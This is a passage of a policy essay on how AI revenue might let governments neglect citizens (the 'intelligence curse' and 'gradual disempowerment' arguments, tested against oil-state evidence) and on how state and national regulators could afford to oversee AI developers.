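Some writers worry less about governments with too little money than about the opposite case, in which AI makes governments rich without the help of their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil. Rulers who get their money from oil have little need for educated, healthy workers to tax, and often neglect them. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies would have the same reason to neglect people once AI did most of the work. They propose spreading the technology widely so that ordinary people keep economic power.

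*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fill its army, and has often had to grant them rights in exchange. If machines could do all of this, elections and courts might survive, but people would have less power to make the state respect them. This could happen without a hostile AI or a coup, because each step, such as replacing a clerk or taxing a data center instead of a payroll, would look sensible on its own.

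When a working resident moves away today, a state or town loses tax revenue. If most of its revenue came from servers, the government would lose little when a resident left, and it would save the cost of schooling any children in the family. Some American suburbs already welcome offices and resist family housing, because offices pay property tax and send no children to school. A county that got most of its revenue from data centers might treat most of its residents as a net expense.

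Evidence from oil supports part of the theory. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found in *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008) that American states which relied more on oil and minerals grew more slowly and had less competitive elections for governor. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that becoming more dependent on oil did not generally make them less democratic, even though oil wealth and dictatorship often occur together. Many oil dictatorships were dictatorships before they found oil, while Norway was already a democracy and remains one.

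The obvious objection to this theory is that governments also depend on residents' votes. Retired people pay little tax on wages, but governments look after them because they vote in large numbers. Alaska's government draws heavily on oil and investments and has no income tax, yet it pays residents a yearly dividend. Loudoun County relies heavily on taxing data centers, so under the theory its officials should have been among the last in the country to listen to residents. But in 2025, after residents complained, the county took away data centers' automatic right to build in many areas.

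Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need people in other ways. Loudoun's officials hire residents, and Alaska needs workers to run its oil fields. No government has yet been able to do without human labor altogether, so nobody can test the theory against a real case. It seems most persuasive for a country whose democracy is already weak, and least persuasive for an American county where supervisors face voters every four years. For states, a shortage of money is the nearer problem over the next several years, because the profits that would free them from depending on taxpayers mostly go to places they can't tax.

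### Cheaper oversight, or someone else's

AI could do some of the regulators' work. If five large developers each sent California a risk summary every three months, the state would receive 20 a year, which two people could read without help. AI would be more useful for searching thousands of complaints about hiring tools, or for testing whether a lender's system treats similar applicants alike. New York's financial regulator adopted its first policy on using AI at the end of 2025. Its acting superintendent, Asrow (2026), testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that the policy allows staff to use AI in supervision, research and investigations, and that using it also helps them understand its risks. If Agrawal and Fox are right that larger governments gain more from such tools, California and New York would benefit more than Colorado.

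The tools don't solve the harder problem of checking whether a company's safety report is true. For that, a regulator would need access to the company's model, computers to run it on and people who can design the tests. It would probably also have to use a model made by one of the companies it was checking, which is tolerable for sorting complaints but awkward for judging whether that company has hidden something.

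Experience within the regulator seems to matter more. Asrow testified that the department had tripled its virtual currency team over four years and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. The department bills the industries it supervises, so the team could grow without competing with schools for money. The department's new AI office has the same funding advantage and colleagues who have already learned to regulate an unfamiliar technology.

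A national regulator would avoid several of these difficulties because it does not have to worry about a company moving to Texas and needs to assemble a team of specialists only once. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the national government, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 30 times California's request. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the makers of the largest models, so that oversight would continue even if a region lost its wage-tax revenue.

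The RAISE Act already allows for this. If federal rules on reporting incidents are at least as strict as New York's, the state can let companies follow those instead, provided they send New York a copy. The state can withdraw that permission if the federal rules weaken. This power could become important, because the federal government relies even more than the states on taxing wages and has spent the past year trying to remove state AI laws.
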